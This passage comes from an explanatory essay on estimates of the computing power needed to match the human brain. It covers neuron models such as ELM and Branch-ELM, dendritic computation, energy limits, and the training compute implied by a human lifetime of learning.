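1. Let the trace of recent input at each synapse fade a little, and add any new spike.
2. Feed the traces and the current memory into a small network with one hidden layer.
3. Let each memory unit fade at its own rate, and add the small network's output to it.
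4. Take a weighted sum of the memory units to predict the voltage and the probability of a spike.

The ELM neuron passed the 0.991 threshold with about 53,000 adjustable parameters, compared with roughly 10 million for the seven-layer network. A version called Branch-ELM needed about 8,000. Branch-ELM first adds up the inputs of neighbouring synapses, as a stretch of dendrite might, and passes only the branch totals to the small network. An LSTM, a standard type of network with memory, needed 266,000. Much of the reduction therefore comes from having a memory.

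The costs can be compared by counting each weight as one multiply-add per millisecond. This works for the seven-layer network, whose 9 million multiply-adds are close to its number of parameters. For the ELM neuron, 53,000 parameters × 2 FLOP per multiply-add × 1,000 milliseconds per second gives about 1e8 FLOP/s. Branch-ELM comes to 1.6e7 FLOP/s, or nearly 2e7 if the arithmetic for decaying the synaptic traces is included.

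| Model of the rat cell | Parameters | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for 16 billion cortical neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | about 10 million | 2e10 | 3e20 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 5e8 | 9e18 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 1e8 | 2e18 |
| Branch-ELM neuron | 8,000 | 2e7 | 3e17 |

Changing the model alone lowers the estimate by three orders of magnitude, even though all four models imitate the same cell to the same standard. In 2020, Carlsmith gave the possibility of a smaller network as one reason for caution, and he was right. The change of model and the correction for the cerebellum together lower the total from 2e21 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

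Spieler and colleagues found that accuracy dropped substantially when they removed the ELM neuron's hidden layer, so the model needs non-linear interactions between inputs, which a point neuron lacks. It also needed between 10 and 20 memory units, many more than the one or two variables in the usual simplified models. Integrate-and-fire models did worse than an ELM neuron with only a few memory units. The most useful fading time for the memory units was around 25 milliseconds, which is typical of the membranes of cortical neurons.

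A test on random input is also easier than the test with clustered and synchronised spikes that the seven-layer network passed. Shallow networks did worse on the harder test, so a small model has to pass it too before it can count as a full replacement. A model that also had to learn would need more compute. It is also unclear how well the simulation matches a real rat neuron. The computational neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that there is no reliable way to measure how a neuron responds to a specific pattern of input across its synapses. All the models in the table copy a simulation, so they lack any mechanism that the simulation lacks.

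### Counting the branches

Long before these experiments, neuroscientists had a low-compute model of what dendrites add. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel compared a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, with a two-layer network. In the first layer, each of several dozen thin branches adds up its inputs and passes the total through an S-shaped curve. In the second, the cell body adds up the branches' outputs and converts the result into a firing rate. Carlsmith reports that the two-layer version explained 94% of the variance in the cell's responses, compared with 82% for a single layer.

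A model like this takes very little compute. Forty branches at 11 FLOP each (ten for the curve and one to add the result at the cell body) take about 440 FLOP per evaluation, or 4.4e5 FLOP/s at a thousand evaluations per second. But Poirazi's team predicted how often the cell fires, while Beniaguev's predicted in which millisecond it fires, and this difference explains some of the gap between the two estimates. Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are sufficient in many parts of the brain but not all, and some circuits clearly depend on timing. The endnotes in Open Philanthropy's edition, for example, cite owl neurons that change their firing rate when the gap between a sound's arrival at the two ears changes by less than a hundredth of a millisecond.

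Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a general reason to expect that simulating dendrites takes little compute. A dendrite is a tree, so each input travels down one path to the cell body, and two signals can interact only where their paths meet. Every meeting point merges two streams into one, so a tree with 1,000 inputs has at most 999 meeting points. The number of places where signals can interact non-linearly is therefore limited by the number of inputs.

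Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, counting 1 FLOP per addition and 10 per non-linear function. With *N* inputs, *k* branches and a cost of *q* per non-linear function, one evaluation costs

$$N + q + k\,(q+1)$$

A point neuron has no separate branches and takes 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP. Ten branches with 100 inputs each bring the total to 1,120, a rise of 11%. In the extreme case of one branch per input, the branches add 11,000 FLOP, about 11 times what the point neuron needs. Ten FLOP is a lot for a non-linear function, and the maximum rise is smaller with functions that need fewer. The seven-layer network needs so much more compute because it doesn't use the tree structure and instead connects each of its 128 first-layer units to all 1,278 input lines.

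Carlsmith points out a weakness in the argument: it assumes that a point neuron already uses one FLOP for every input at every time-step. The low estimates of the brain's compute instead count one FLOP per arriving spike, and spikes are rare. A neuron with 1,000 inputs that each carry one spike per second receives about one spike per millisecond. Updating a point neuron every millisecond then takes about 11 FLOP per update, one for the spike and ten for deciding whether to fire. If 100 branches also need updating every millisecond, the total rises to about 1,100 FLOP, a hundred times as much, and with 1,000 branches it is a thousand times as much.

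That comes to 1.1e6 FLOP per second for 100 branches and 1.1e7 for 1,000. The second figure is close to the compute the Branch-ELM neuron needs. This agreement is somewhat reassuring because the estimates come from different methods, counting branches and fitting a simulation.

Updating every branch every millisecond may be unnecessary. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, suggested collecting a neuron's inputs over a longer period and computing all its spikes for that period at once. The period can't be longer than the time a spike takes to travel around a loop of neurons and affect the cell that sent it. Dendritic spikes that travel backwards through the tree complicate this approach because they let a branch influence others upstream.

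Neuroscientists disagree about how many parts a model of a neuron needs. Carlsmith heard second-hand that Mel estimates about five dendritic subunits would be enough. In the endnotes that Open Philanthropy published, Konrad Kording guesses that reproducing a neuron's firing decisions would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of compartments. Shaul Druckmann is sceptical of the tree argument, but he expects future models of human intelligence to reproduce such non-linear effects with less computation than biophysical simulation requires.

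### Human neurons

A human neuron might take more compute to reproduce than the rat cell. Albert Gidon and colleagues recorded from dendrites in slices of human cortex and found a new kind of calcium spike in pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 (*Science*, 2020). Unlike ordinary spikes, which are all-or-nothing, these were largest when the stimulus was just strong enough to trigger them and shrank as it grew stronger.

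Because this response peaks at one active input and falls away at two, a single dendrite can compute XOR ("exclusive or"), a function of two inputs that is on when exactly one of them is on. A point neuron cannot compute XOR if it fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold *θ*. The threshold cannot be negative, because the neuron must stay silent when both inputs are off. For the neuron to fire for each input alone, both weights must be greater than *θ*. Their sum is then also greater than *θ*, so the neuron wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

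The result became well known because textbooks use XOR to show why artificial networks need more than one layer. As evidence about compute, though, it is weak. With inputs of 0 or 1 and *t* as their sum, the function

$$f(t) = \max(0,\,t) - 2\max(0,\,t-1)$$

gives 0, 1 and 0 for *t* = 0, 1 and 2, and evaluating it takes about six FLOP, including the addition. A dendrite that computes XOR does something a point neuron can't, but it does not take much arithmetic to copy. The cost would rise substantially only if each neuron had a great many such branches working independently, and the budget for 1,000 branches already allows for that. The recordings also came from tissue outside the brain, so they do not show that people's neurons compute XOR while they think.

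A biophysical simulation would need an extra mechanism to produce these spikes, but an input-output model can account for them by changing the shape of a curve.

Beniaguev proposed a more general way to compare species, which is to train networks on each type of cell and use the size of the network needed to reproduce a cell as an index of its computing power. Ido Aizenbud, Beniaguev, Segev, London and colleagues developed an index of this kind in a 2024 preprint. They found that simulated human pyramidal cells were significantly more complex than simulated rat ones, mainly because human cells have larger and differently branched dendrites and denser, more strongly non-linear NMDA receptors.

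An index like this ranks cells but does not measure the compute needed to reproduce them. The ELM neuron imitated the rat cell with less than a hundredth of the parameters of the seven-layer network, so the size of a network reflects the type of network as much as the cell. Size is an even weaker guide to what a neuron can do. Carlsmith notes that predicting a hurricane may require a supercomputer, but the hurricane cannot do everything the supercomputer can. One way to test a neuron's abilities, suggested in the rat study, is to teach a cell a task that normally takes a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could do it.

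If a human cell needed ten times the arithmetic of the Branch-ELM neuron, which represents a rat-like cell, 16 billion human cells would need about 3e18 FLOP/s. That is less than a five-hundredth of the 2e21 FLOP/s that Carlsmith derived from the seven-layer network.

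## The cost of doing what the whole brain does

All the models of the rat neuron, from the seven-layer network down to Branch-ELM, have to produce nearly the same spikes as the cell they replace. But a machine that does the brain's tasks can use any method that lets it answer a question or write a program as well as a person does. *F* is a number of FLOP/s that is enough to run such a machine.

By Carlsmith's definition, *F* is enough if a computer with *F* FLOP/s could, given the right software, perform any task that a human brain can. A task is a specified relation between inputs and outputs, often with a deadline. His examples include reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and writing a review as good as an average reviewer's within a week, and getting a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam mathematics competition in six hours. Consciousness falls outside the definition if it is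 something other than a relation between inputs and outputs. The definition does cover learning, because brains can acquire new skills over months. The computer has to match one ordinary brain, not combine the best skills of everyone alive.

### Sufficient compute and minimum compute

In Carlsmith's comparison, a builder studies one bridge to learn how many bricks are enough, without looking for the most efficient design. Similarly, a program that copies the work of every neuron would show that the FLOP/s it uses are enough to do what the brain does, but the minimum could be far lower.

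Carlsmith shows how far too high such an estimate can be by applying the same reasoning to a machine whose speed is known. The V100 graphics chip has about 2e10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 1e9 times per second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick, which comes to 2e19 FLOP/s. The chip actually does 1e14, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. An estimate can also be too low if it is based on a model that leaves out something essential, because that model would not do the tasks.

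Some tasks may require nearly as much compute as the brain uses. Paul Christiano expected that, for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are nearly as efficient as possible and use most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim.

People who ask for the FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain often have something else in mind. Carlsmith sorts the possible meanings into four groups:

1. The FLOP/s required to do the brain's tasks, by any method.
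2. The FLOP/s required to do them in a way that resembles the brain's.
3. The FLOP/s required by a system that some realistic training process or engineering effort could find.
4. A rating based on some other analogy with manufactured computers.

None of the four measures is easy to estimate. The least compute that any method would need is hard to infer from the brain, which is only one example. Requiring the method to resemble the brain means choosing how close the resemblance must be, and emulation estimates range from 1e15 to 1e43 FLOP/s depending on that choice. The compute needed by a method that training can find depends on AI research as much as on brains. Analogies with manufactured computers tend to reduce to one of the other three measures when examined. Carlsmith avoids choosing among the measures by estimating only how much compute would be enough, though this is closest to the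 "any method" measure.

### From arriving spikes to 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s

His main estimate counts the arithmetic needed to reproduce the signals between cells and the way learning changes them. In symbols, the budget is roughly

$$F \approx S\,(a + b) + N\,d$$

where *S* is the number of spikes arriving at synapses per second, *a* is the FLOP needed to pass on each one, *b* is the FLOP per arriving spike for learning, *N* is the number of neurons and *d* is the FLOP/s each neuron needs to decide when to fire.

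The value of *S*, 1e13 to 1e15, depends on a low average firing rate, and the best evidence that the rate is low is the brain's energy use. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex fire about 0.16 times per second on average. An average of 1.8 times per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would take more than the whole body consumes. Electrodes often record higher rates, but they tend to pick up the most active cells.

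For *a*, Carlsmith uses 1 to 100 FLOP. The lower figure is the point neuron's single addition. Eight bits of precision would probably be enough for it, since most estimates of a synapse's storage capacity are below five bits. The upper figure leaves room for more complicated synapses. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who designs brain-inspired circuits, allowed 40 FLOP per spike for the way a synapse's channels open and close over time.

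The low estimate for *d* is 100 FLOP/s, which assumes one simple operation every 10 milliseconds. The high estimate is about 1e6 FLOP/s, from the single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model, which Carlsmith thinks is more detailed than the brain's tasks require. His default is about 1e4 FLOP/s, from Izhikevich's model.

The compute needed for learning is harder to estimate, because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns. A Hebbian rule, which strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity of the cells on both sides, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the compute needed to run the network. A more elaborate model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi, in which each synapse has several interacting variables, might multiply the compute by 2 to 30, though Carlsmith is very unsure of this figure.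 All of these estimates fit within 100 FLOP per arriving spike. Many of the changes involved in learning are also slow. In adult mice, for example, only 3% to 5% of the small spines on dendrites appeared or disappeared over two weeks.

| Part of the budget | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on arriving spikes | 1e13 × 1 = 1e13 | 1e15 × 100 = 1e17 |
| Deciding when to fire | 1e11 × 100 = 1e13 | 1e11 × 1e6 = 1e17 |
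| Learning | under 1e13 | 1e15 × 100 = 1e17 |

The sum is about 3e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith rounds to 1e13 to 1e17. He began with one FLOP per spike and then allowed a margin of up to a hundredfold, so the agreement between the rows is not independent confirmation.

He adds no compute for the brain's other signals, such as neuropeptides and the activity of glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells). These signals may well matter for the brain's tasks, but most are slower than spikes or less precisely aimed. A neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet of neuropeptide. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, so allowing as much compute for each glial cell as for each neuron would only double the total, and by one estimate a glial cell uses about 3% of a neuron's energy.

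The estimate depends most on the choice to count operations per spike rather than per time-step. A program that had to update every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike arrived, would need 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s at one FLOP per update. The spike-based range may also be too high, because activity in local networks of thousands of neurons seems to vary along only about ten dimensions. A program might therefore be able to model groups of neurons instead of individual cells.

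Carlsmith finds the reasons for lower figures more convincing than those for higher ones. He thinks 1e15 FLOP/s is probably enough for the tasks, and that there is less than a 10% chance they need more than 1e21. These are his personal estimates, and he says experts have not reached a consensus.

### Checking the estimate against vision and energy

Another approach is to take a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scale up the compute required to the whole brain. Moravec did this with the retina, which he estimated at 1e9 operations per second, but he counted only the detection of edges and movement. The retina also anticipates motion, adapts to the level of light and signals when an expected flash fails to appear.

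Newer neural networks predict the spikes of the retina's output cells directly and need much more compute. Carlsmith estimated 1e7 and 1e8 FLOP/s per output cell for two of them, or 1e13 and 1e14 FLOP/s for a retina with a million such cells. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, energy or synapses, so scaling up gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

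These estimates depend heavily on how many cells share a network. The first of the two takes 2e10 FLOP to predict one cell for one second, and Carlsmith gets 1e7 per cell by assuming that 2,500 cells share the network. Most of the arithmetic happens in the first layer, as it does in the seven-layer imitation of the rat neuron, and the networks' builders aimed to predict spikes accurately, not with little compute. The high estimates are therefore weak evidence for a high *F*.

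The visual cortex gives lower figures. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, needs about 1e9 FLOP per image, so ten images per second take 1e10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith then has to guess what share of the visual cortex does comparable work, and how much more compute the network would need to see as well as a person. His middle guesses are 1% of the visual cortex, which is 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's neurons, and a factor of 100:

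$$\frac{10^{10}\times 100}{0.0001\ \text{to}\ 0.001} = 10^{15}\ \text{to}\ 10^{16}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

Other guesses give results from 1e13 to 3e17. He calls these guesses "very made-up", and with two such inputs the match to his main range could be luck. Still, the calculation implies that someone who believes in a much higher figure has to accept either that the visual cortex devotes a tiny fraction of its capacity to recognising objects, or that today's networks use thousands of times less compute than recognition takes.

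Physics offers a ceiling. Landauer's principle sets the least energy that a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information:

$$E = kT\ln 2$$

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At body temperature, *E* is about 3e-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7e21 bits per second. Anders Sandberg's published ceiling is about 2e22 irreversible operations per second. He used 1.3e-21 joules per bit, which is what the formula gives if you use the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm, so his ceiling is probably a little over twice the correct figure.

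Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. Carlsmith calculates that an ideal computer on the brain's energy budget could do about 7e21 FLOP/s, or 1e21 if each operation handles eight bits. With multiplication circuits of the current design, it could do about 1e19. But the brain doesn't do floating-point arithmetic, and in theory a computer can carry out very long calculations while erasing few bits. The principle therefore does not strictly cap *F*, although various experts told Carlsmith they were confident that the brain's tasks need far fewer FLOP/s than this.

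The energy limit applies however complicated neurons are, because dendrites run on the same 20 watts as the rest of the brain. Scaling the seven-layer network up to the whole brain gives 2e21 FLOP/s, which is above the eight-bit ceiling. That figure could be right only if the brain avoids erasing bits to a remarkable degree. It is much more likely that the network does far more arithmetic than the cell's behaviour requires, as smaller models of the same cell confirm.

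A rougher check compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, multiplied the brain's estimated communication rate by supercomputers' ratio of FLOP/s to communication and got 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. Christiano instead compared the brain with a V100 chip and found that the brain communicates no better than the chip, which would suggest 1e14 FLOP/s or less.

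### Whether a more complex neuron raises *F*

Headlines about the computing power of single neurons usually go straight from the neuron to the brain. The inference has three premises:

1. The complexity occurs in living brains during ordinary behaviour.
2. The brain's performance of its tasks depends on it.
3. No cheaper method gives the same performance.

All three have to hold before a discovery about neurons shows that *F* is higher than a simpler model of the neuron implies.

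Much of the evidence about dendrites comes from tissue slices or simulations, and some effects appear only when inputs arrive in particular patterns. The best evidence from living animals is a 2017 study by Jason Moore and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles. Electrodes inside dendrites had killed the cells when animals moved, so the team placed electrodes near the dendrites instead. In freely moving rats, dendrites spiked about five times as often as cell bodies during deep sleep, and ten times as often while the rats explored.

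This is good evidence that dendrites are active in living brains. One of the researchers, Mayank Mehta, went further, according to an article reproduced in the blog post *Hey Mom Talking to My Mother 648* (2017). He reasoned that because dendrites have nearly 100 times the volume of cell bodies, the brain might have more than 100 times the computing capacity scientists had assumed.

Volume is a poor measure of compute, and Carlsmith's estimate already includes the compute for every spike that arrives at a dendrite. A direct count gives a better estimate of the extra compute that dendritic spikes need. If each neuron has 100 branches, each branch spikes ten times per second, and each of these spikes takes 10 FLOP to model, the extra compute is 1e4 FLOP/s per neuron, or 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain. If the program has to check every branch every millisecond, the total is about 1e17 FLOP/s. Both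 figures are within Carlsmith's range.

Moore's team suggested that dendritic spikes might account for most of the energy neural tissue consumes. If they do, evolution is unlikely to have kept them unless they were useful. Dendrites also seem to matter in several circuits with known functions, including some that help mice navigate.

But a brain can depend on a mechanism without depending on its details. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce the rhythms that move the stomach's muscles. Astrid Prinz and colleagues simulated 20 million versions of a three-cell model of such a circuit and found that very different channel and synapse settings produced nearly the same rhythm. Eve Marder, an expert on these cells, cautions that the biological details help the animal move smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most models don't capture.

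Noise is another reason for doubt. Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman changed a single spike in a large simulated network, and within half a second the whole network was firing differently. Real brains work despite constant disturbances of this size, so they can't rely everywhere on the exact timing of each spike. Neuroscientists don't know what most circuits beyond the senses and muscles do, so they can't yet test which details those circuits need.

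A neuron's complexity can be useful to an animal but add little to the compute needed to reproduce what the neuron does. Locusts jump away from approaching objects, and a neuron that responds to such objects appears to compute logarithms, a product and a sum through the electrical behaviour of its dendrites and cell body. Simulating the cell's biophysics takes a lot of compute, but a program can do the same mathematics in a few operations.

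A simple description isn't always available. Christiano pointed out that a calculation with short inputs and outputs can still take enormous work. Factoring RSA-240, a number about 800 bits long, took about 900 years of processor time. So although a neuron receives perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second, its calculations could take a lot of compute. Nothing suggests, however, that neurons solve problems of this kind. The brain may also exploit physical effects that digital machines imitate inefficiently. For example, two currents that meet in a wire add up by themselves, while a digital adder needs many transistors.

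The claim that no method uses less compute is the hardest of the three to defend, because it covers every possible program and a single counterexample refutes it. The ELM neuron was a counterexample for the rat cell. Engineers can also use fast, reliable parts and start again from scratch, whereas evolution had to build brains from slow, unreliable cells that fit in a skull.

Discoveries about neurons still matter, because Carlsmith's range relies partly on the judgement that simple models of neurons would do the brain's tasks. A mechanism that is active in living brains and matters for behaviour makes this judgement less certain, even if nobody can show that replacing the mechanism would take a lot of compute. The right response is usually to give more probability to high values of *F* without moving the whole estimate up.

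### Predicting a neuron and using one

A neuron may be hard to predict because it is a complicated physical object, like the hurricane in Carlsmith's comparison, and not because it does a lot of useful computing. The digit-classification test that Beniaguev's team proposed would help decide between these explanations. Carlsmith thinks success on tasks that seem to need very large networks would be very strong evidence that neurons can do more than simple models allow. The digit test must also include a point neuron with the same inputs, because a single weighted sum can already tell many digits apart.

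Even a clear success at classifying digits would not justify 2e10 FLOP/s per cell. A network with 100 hidden units classifies the usual 784-pixel digit images well with about 160,000 FLOP per image, or 1.6e6 FLOP/s at ten images per second. If all 16 billion neurons in the cortex could do as much, the total would be about 3e16 FLOP/s. A task is evidence for a high *F* only if every known way of doing it takes a lot of compute, and digit classification can be done with little.

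### The case for a much higher figure

Some neuroscientists think estimates like Carlsmith's are too low or claim more than the evidence supports. Eric Jonas told Carlsmith that active dendrites could conceivably require one to five orders of magnitude more compute than a model that simply adds up inputs. Konrad Kording suggested that the brain might learn by adjusting its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses. Stephen Larson, who works on the worm simulation OpenWorm, prefers to plan for the worst case while it is unknown how much can be simplified. Erik De Schutter argues that many common simplifications are habits of the field with no solid scientific basis.

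Their best argument is that neuroscientists could have missed computation in neurons that takes many operations to reproduce. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s, and found interesting patterns but no useful account of how it processes information. If such methods fail on a chip that engineers fully understand, their failure to find this kind of computation in neurons is weak evidence that it isn't there. Simple models have also done best in places like the retina, where experiments are easiest, and Carlsmith admits that the way he found his experts may have favoured those who lean towards low figures.

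Dettmers (2015), in *Brain vs Deep Learning Singularity*, reached a figure of this size, about 1e21 FLOP/s, by adding up computations that dendrites and other parts of neurons might perform. That is nearly two million times the practical speed of the fastest computer of 2013, and he used it to argue against predictions of superhuman AI by 2030. Like the emulation estimates, his figure counts the computation that the brain's own method might involve, and a machine that works differently may not need that much.

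The sceptics show that *F* is more uncertain than the single figure of 1e15 suggests, but they do not make 1e21 likely. Raising the simplest budget of 1e13 to 1e15 FLOP/s by the full five orders of magnitude gives 1e18 to 1e20, even if dendrites need as much compute as Jonas could conceive and no shortcut exists.

### Kurzweil's two figures

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil distinguished these quantities in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He estimated the compute needed to reproduce what the brain does by scaling up from working models of small regions. A model of how the auditory system locates sounds led to an estimate of 1e14 calculations per second for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum used 1e8 calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron, which gives 1e15 for the brain's 1e11 neurons.

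He proposed an upper bound of 1e19 for simulating a particular person's personality. He multiplied 1e14 connections by about 200 signals per second, rounded the result to 1e16, and allowed 1,000 calculations per signal to cover the interactions in dendrites. The bound exceeds Carlsmith's range mostly because of the firing rate he used. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, with the other figures unchanged, the estimate is 1e16 to 1e17, which is inside that range.

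The book's epilogue, online as *Singularity is Near Epilogue*, gives only one range for a human brain, 1e16 to 1e19 calculations per second. Even the low end is above both of his estimates for reproducing the brain's functions. Someone who took a figure from the epilogue would lose the distinction the earlier estimates made.

### How many copies could run

*F* also determines how many copies of a trained system the same hardware can run. The Fugaku supercomputer could run 400 copies if each needs 1e15 FLOP/s, but if each needs 1e21 FLOP/s, a single copy would require 2,500 Fugakus.

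The hardware price of each copy rises in proportion to the FLOP/s it needs. At the 2020 price of about $10,000 for a V100, one copy costs $100,000 at 1e15 FLOP/s, $10 million at 1e17 and $100 billion at 1e21. A system that runs at the speed of one person would make sense for ordinary work only at the lowest of these prices. The hardware would cost more if the chips lacked memory or ran below full speed. It could cost less if each copy didn't keep learning, because Carlsmith's budget includes learning. Developers of an existing AI system can measure the FLOP/s each copy uses, so they don't need a brain estimate to work out how many copies they can run.

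## The compute of a human lifetime of learning

Running cost *F* is a rate, but the forecast formula needs a total, the training compute *C*. The simplest way to get a total is to multiply the rate by the time a person takes to grow up. Cotra did this for one of her anchors, which rests on the hypothesis that training an advanced AI system takes about as much compute as one brain gets through between birth and adulthood. With *t* for the time in seconds, lifetime compute is

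$$L = F \times t$$

Thirty years is about 9.5e8 seconds, which rounds to 1e9. At 1e15 FLOP/s, *L* is therefore 1e24 FLOP.

The choice of age hardly matters. Someone who stops the clock at 18 and leaves out eight hours of sleep a night gets about 40% of that figure. The uncertainty in *F* matters far more, because it passes straight through to the total:

| Source of *F* | *F* (FLOP/s) | Lifetime compute (FLOP) | Cost at 1e17 FLOP per dollar |
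|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of Carlsmith's main range | 1e13 | 1e22 | $100,000 |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 1e15 | 1e24 | $10 million |
| High end of his main range | 1e17 | 1e26 | $1 billion |
| Branch-ELM model of every cortical neuron | 3e17 | 3e26 | $3 billion |
| Seven-layer network for every neuron | 2e21 | 2e30 | $20 trillion |

(Cotra considered 1e17 FLOP per dollar optimistic for 2020.) Lifetime compute is proportional to *F*, so a discovery that multiplied *F* by two million would raise lifetime compute from 1e24 to 2e30 FLOP. A discovery that neurons are harder to simulate would not change lifetime compute unless it also changed *F*.

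### What the multiplication assumes

*L* is the compute that a computer of speed *F* performs in thirty years. Using *L* as a guess at training compute assumes that training an AI system resembles growing up, and the systems that existed when Cotra wrote did not learn much like children. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Cotra converts to about 3,000 years of reading at human speed. According to Astral Codex Ten, this took about 1e23 FLOP. GPT-3 therefore had a hundred times as much experience as a person gets in thirty years, and its training used a tenth of *L*. That is about 1e12 FLOP for each second of human-speed reading, a thousandth of the brain's 1e15. Cotra still judged GPT-3 much less useful than a person in virtually all jobs that consist of working with language.

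The calculation also counts the whole brain at its full rate for the whole time, including the neurons that control breathing and the hours in which the child learns nothing. A developer might be able to leave out some of this compute, in which case *L* is too high.

*L* could also be too low, and that error could be much larger. *L* counts only the compute since birth, so it leaves out anything the newborn brain already has. If evolution gave the newborn a valuable start, a system that begins without one needs more than *L* unless its designers supply the missing part.

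### What the newborn brings

Cotra thinks natural selection spent hundreds of millions of generations improving animals' ability to learn by shaping the brain's architecture, its motivation and attention, its development through childhood and the rules by which synapses change. Professional players of the video game StarCraft have practiced for a few years, while AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft system, trained on 400,000 years of play. She takes gaps like this as a sign that people learn with much better methods than the hand-written algorithms AI developers use.

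The usual reply is that a newborn can't have inherited very much, because the genome is small. It has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or 6e9 bits (about 750 megabytes). An adult brain with 1e14 synapses at five bits each stores about 5e14 bits, roughly 80,000 times as much. The genome therefore can't list the adult's synaptic strengths, so most of what an adult knows has to come from experience.

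The genome's small size is a good argument against the idea that babies are born with finished knowledge, but Cotra's objection is about the ability to learn, which could take very little information to specify. Programmers can write the architecture and learning rule of an artificial network in a few thousand lines of code, although it took the field decades to find ones that work well. Similarly, the size of the genome doesn't limit how much searching evolution did to find the brain's ability to learn.

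Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes one way a small genome could still give the brain a strong inheritance. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns from experience and a part that steers the learning. The essay also proposes that evolution built many specific cost functions (measures of error that learning tries to reduce) to teach different parts of the cortex what the animal needs. If so, the cortex could start out nearly blank and still learn the right things quickly.

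The amount to add to *L* depends on how researchers would obtain the inherited part. If they can work it out and write it down, the addition in FLOP is small. If they can only find it by automated search, the total must include the compute used in the search, and at the extreme the forecast has to use the compute of evolution instead.

### Whether complicated neurons make learning dearer

A neuron with active dendrites might need a more complex learning rule as well as a more complex model of its firing. The calculation needs no new term for this, because *F* already includes learning, but Carlsmith's allowance of 1 to 100 FLOP per arriving spike may not be large enough. With 1e14 spikes arriving per second, the allowance comes to 1e14 to 1e16 FLOP/s, or 1e23 to 1e25 FLOP over a lifetime.

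A dendritic version of a Hebbian rule could replace the receiving cell's activity with the state of the local branch. A simple rule of that kind would be

$$\Delta w = \eta\,x\,(u-\theta)$$

Here *x* is a fading trace of recent spikes at the synapse, *u* is the voltage (or calcium level) in the branch, *θ* is the level that separates strengthening from weakening, and *η* scales the change in the weight *w*. One update takes a subtraction, two multiplications and an addition, or 4 FLOP. This count excludes computing *u*, which a program that models the branches has already done.

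The compute needed depends on how often the program applies the rule. Applying it once per arriving spike takes 4e14 FLOP/s, well inside the allowance. Updating every synapse every millisecond takes 4e17 to 4e18 FLOP/s for 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, which would raise lifetime compute to between 4e26 and 4e27 FLOP. Carlsmith regards this switch from spikes to time-steps as the most obvious way to reach a high estimate for learning.

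Most of those updates would do nothing, though. A synapse receives a spike only every one to ten seconds, and if its trace fades with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, *x* is practically zero after 100 milliseconds. The program can stop updating then, which leaves 100 updates, or 400 FLOP, per arriving spike. That is four times the top of Carlsmith's allowance. If 1e14 spikes arrive per second, it gives 4e16 FLOP/s, or 4e25 FLOP over a lifetime. So a learning rule that follows the branch voltage closely could plausibly exceed his allowance for learning, but it would not bring *F* anywhere near 1e21.

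More memory inside each synapse has a similar effect. Benna and Fusi's multi-variable synapses are meant to overcome the tradeoff between forming new memories and keeping old ones. When Kaplanis and colleagues added 30 such variables per synapse to an artificial network, the network took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run, although Carlsmith wasn't sure of the details.

If the brain learns by something like gradient descent, the compute for learning scales with the compute for running the neuron model, because the learning step works backward through the same network to find each weight's share of the error. If a neuron took a thousand times more compute to run, learning would also take a thousand times more, so including learning would still only double the total.

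Second-order methods, which also track how pairs of weights jointly affect the error, could require vastly more compute. A full table of these effects for 1e14 synapses would have 1e28 entries. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he found it extremely implausible that the brain does this, and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone had seen no proposal for how it could.

Konrad Kording has suggested that the brain also tunes its ion channels. If it tunes the density of each channel type on each stretch of dendrite, learning would have about twice as many quantities to adjust as with synapses alone. The rat cell in Beniaguev's study had 639 compartments and 12 types of channel, so at most 7,668 densities, which is within the range of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. Learning would have far more to adjust only if it tuned channels one at a time, since channels far outnumber synapses.

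Energy use and speed each give some reason to think that learning adds little compute to ordinary signalling. Peter Lennie estimated that signalling uses more than half of the cortex's energy, so if compute is proportional to energy, learning less than doubles the total compute. Carlsmith calls this inference very naive, and a process that uses little energy can take a lot of arithmetic to simulate. Some of the processes involved in learning are also slow. An adult brain seems to add at most hundreds of new neurons a day, and neuroscientists call it rapid when a cell switches on a gene within minutes. But some synapses respond to differences of a few milliseconds in the timing of spikes, and a slow change can depend on a quantity that a simulation has to update quickly.

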